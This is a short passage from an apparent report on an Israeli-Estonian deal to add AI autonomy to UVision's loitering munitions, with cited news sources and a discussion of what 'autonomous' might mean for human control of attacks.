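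Israeli manufacturers face the same pressure. In September 2026 UVision agreed with LendurAI, an Estonian company, to add AI and autonomous functions to UVision's loitering munitions for an unnamed NATO country, according to Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (2026) and CPM Defence Network's *Uvision integriert KI-gestützte Autonomie in UxV* (2026). "Autonomous" could mean navigation without satellites, an attack that continues through jamming, or software that selects targets. Only the last would contradict UVision's 2022 assurance that a person controls every Hero attack.
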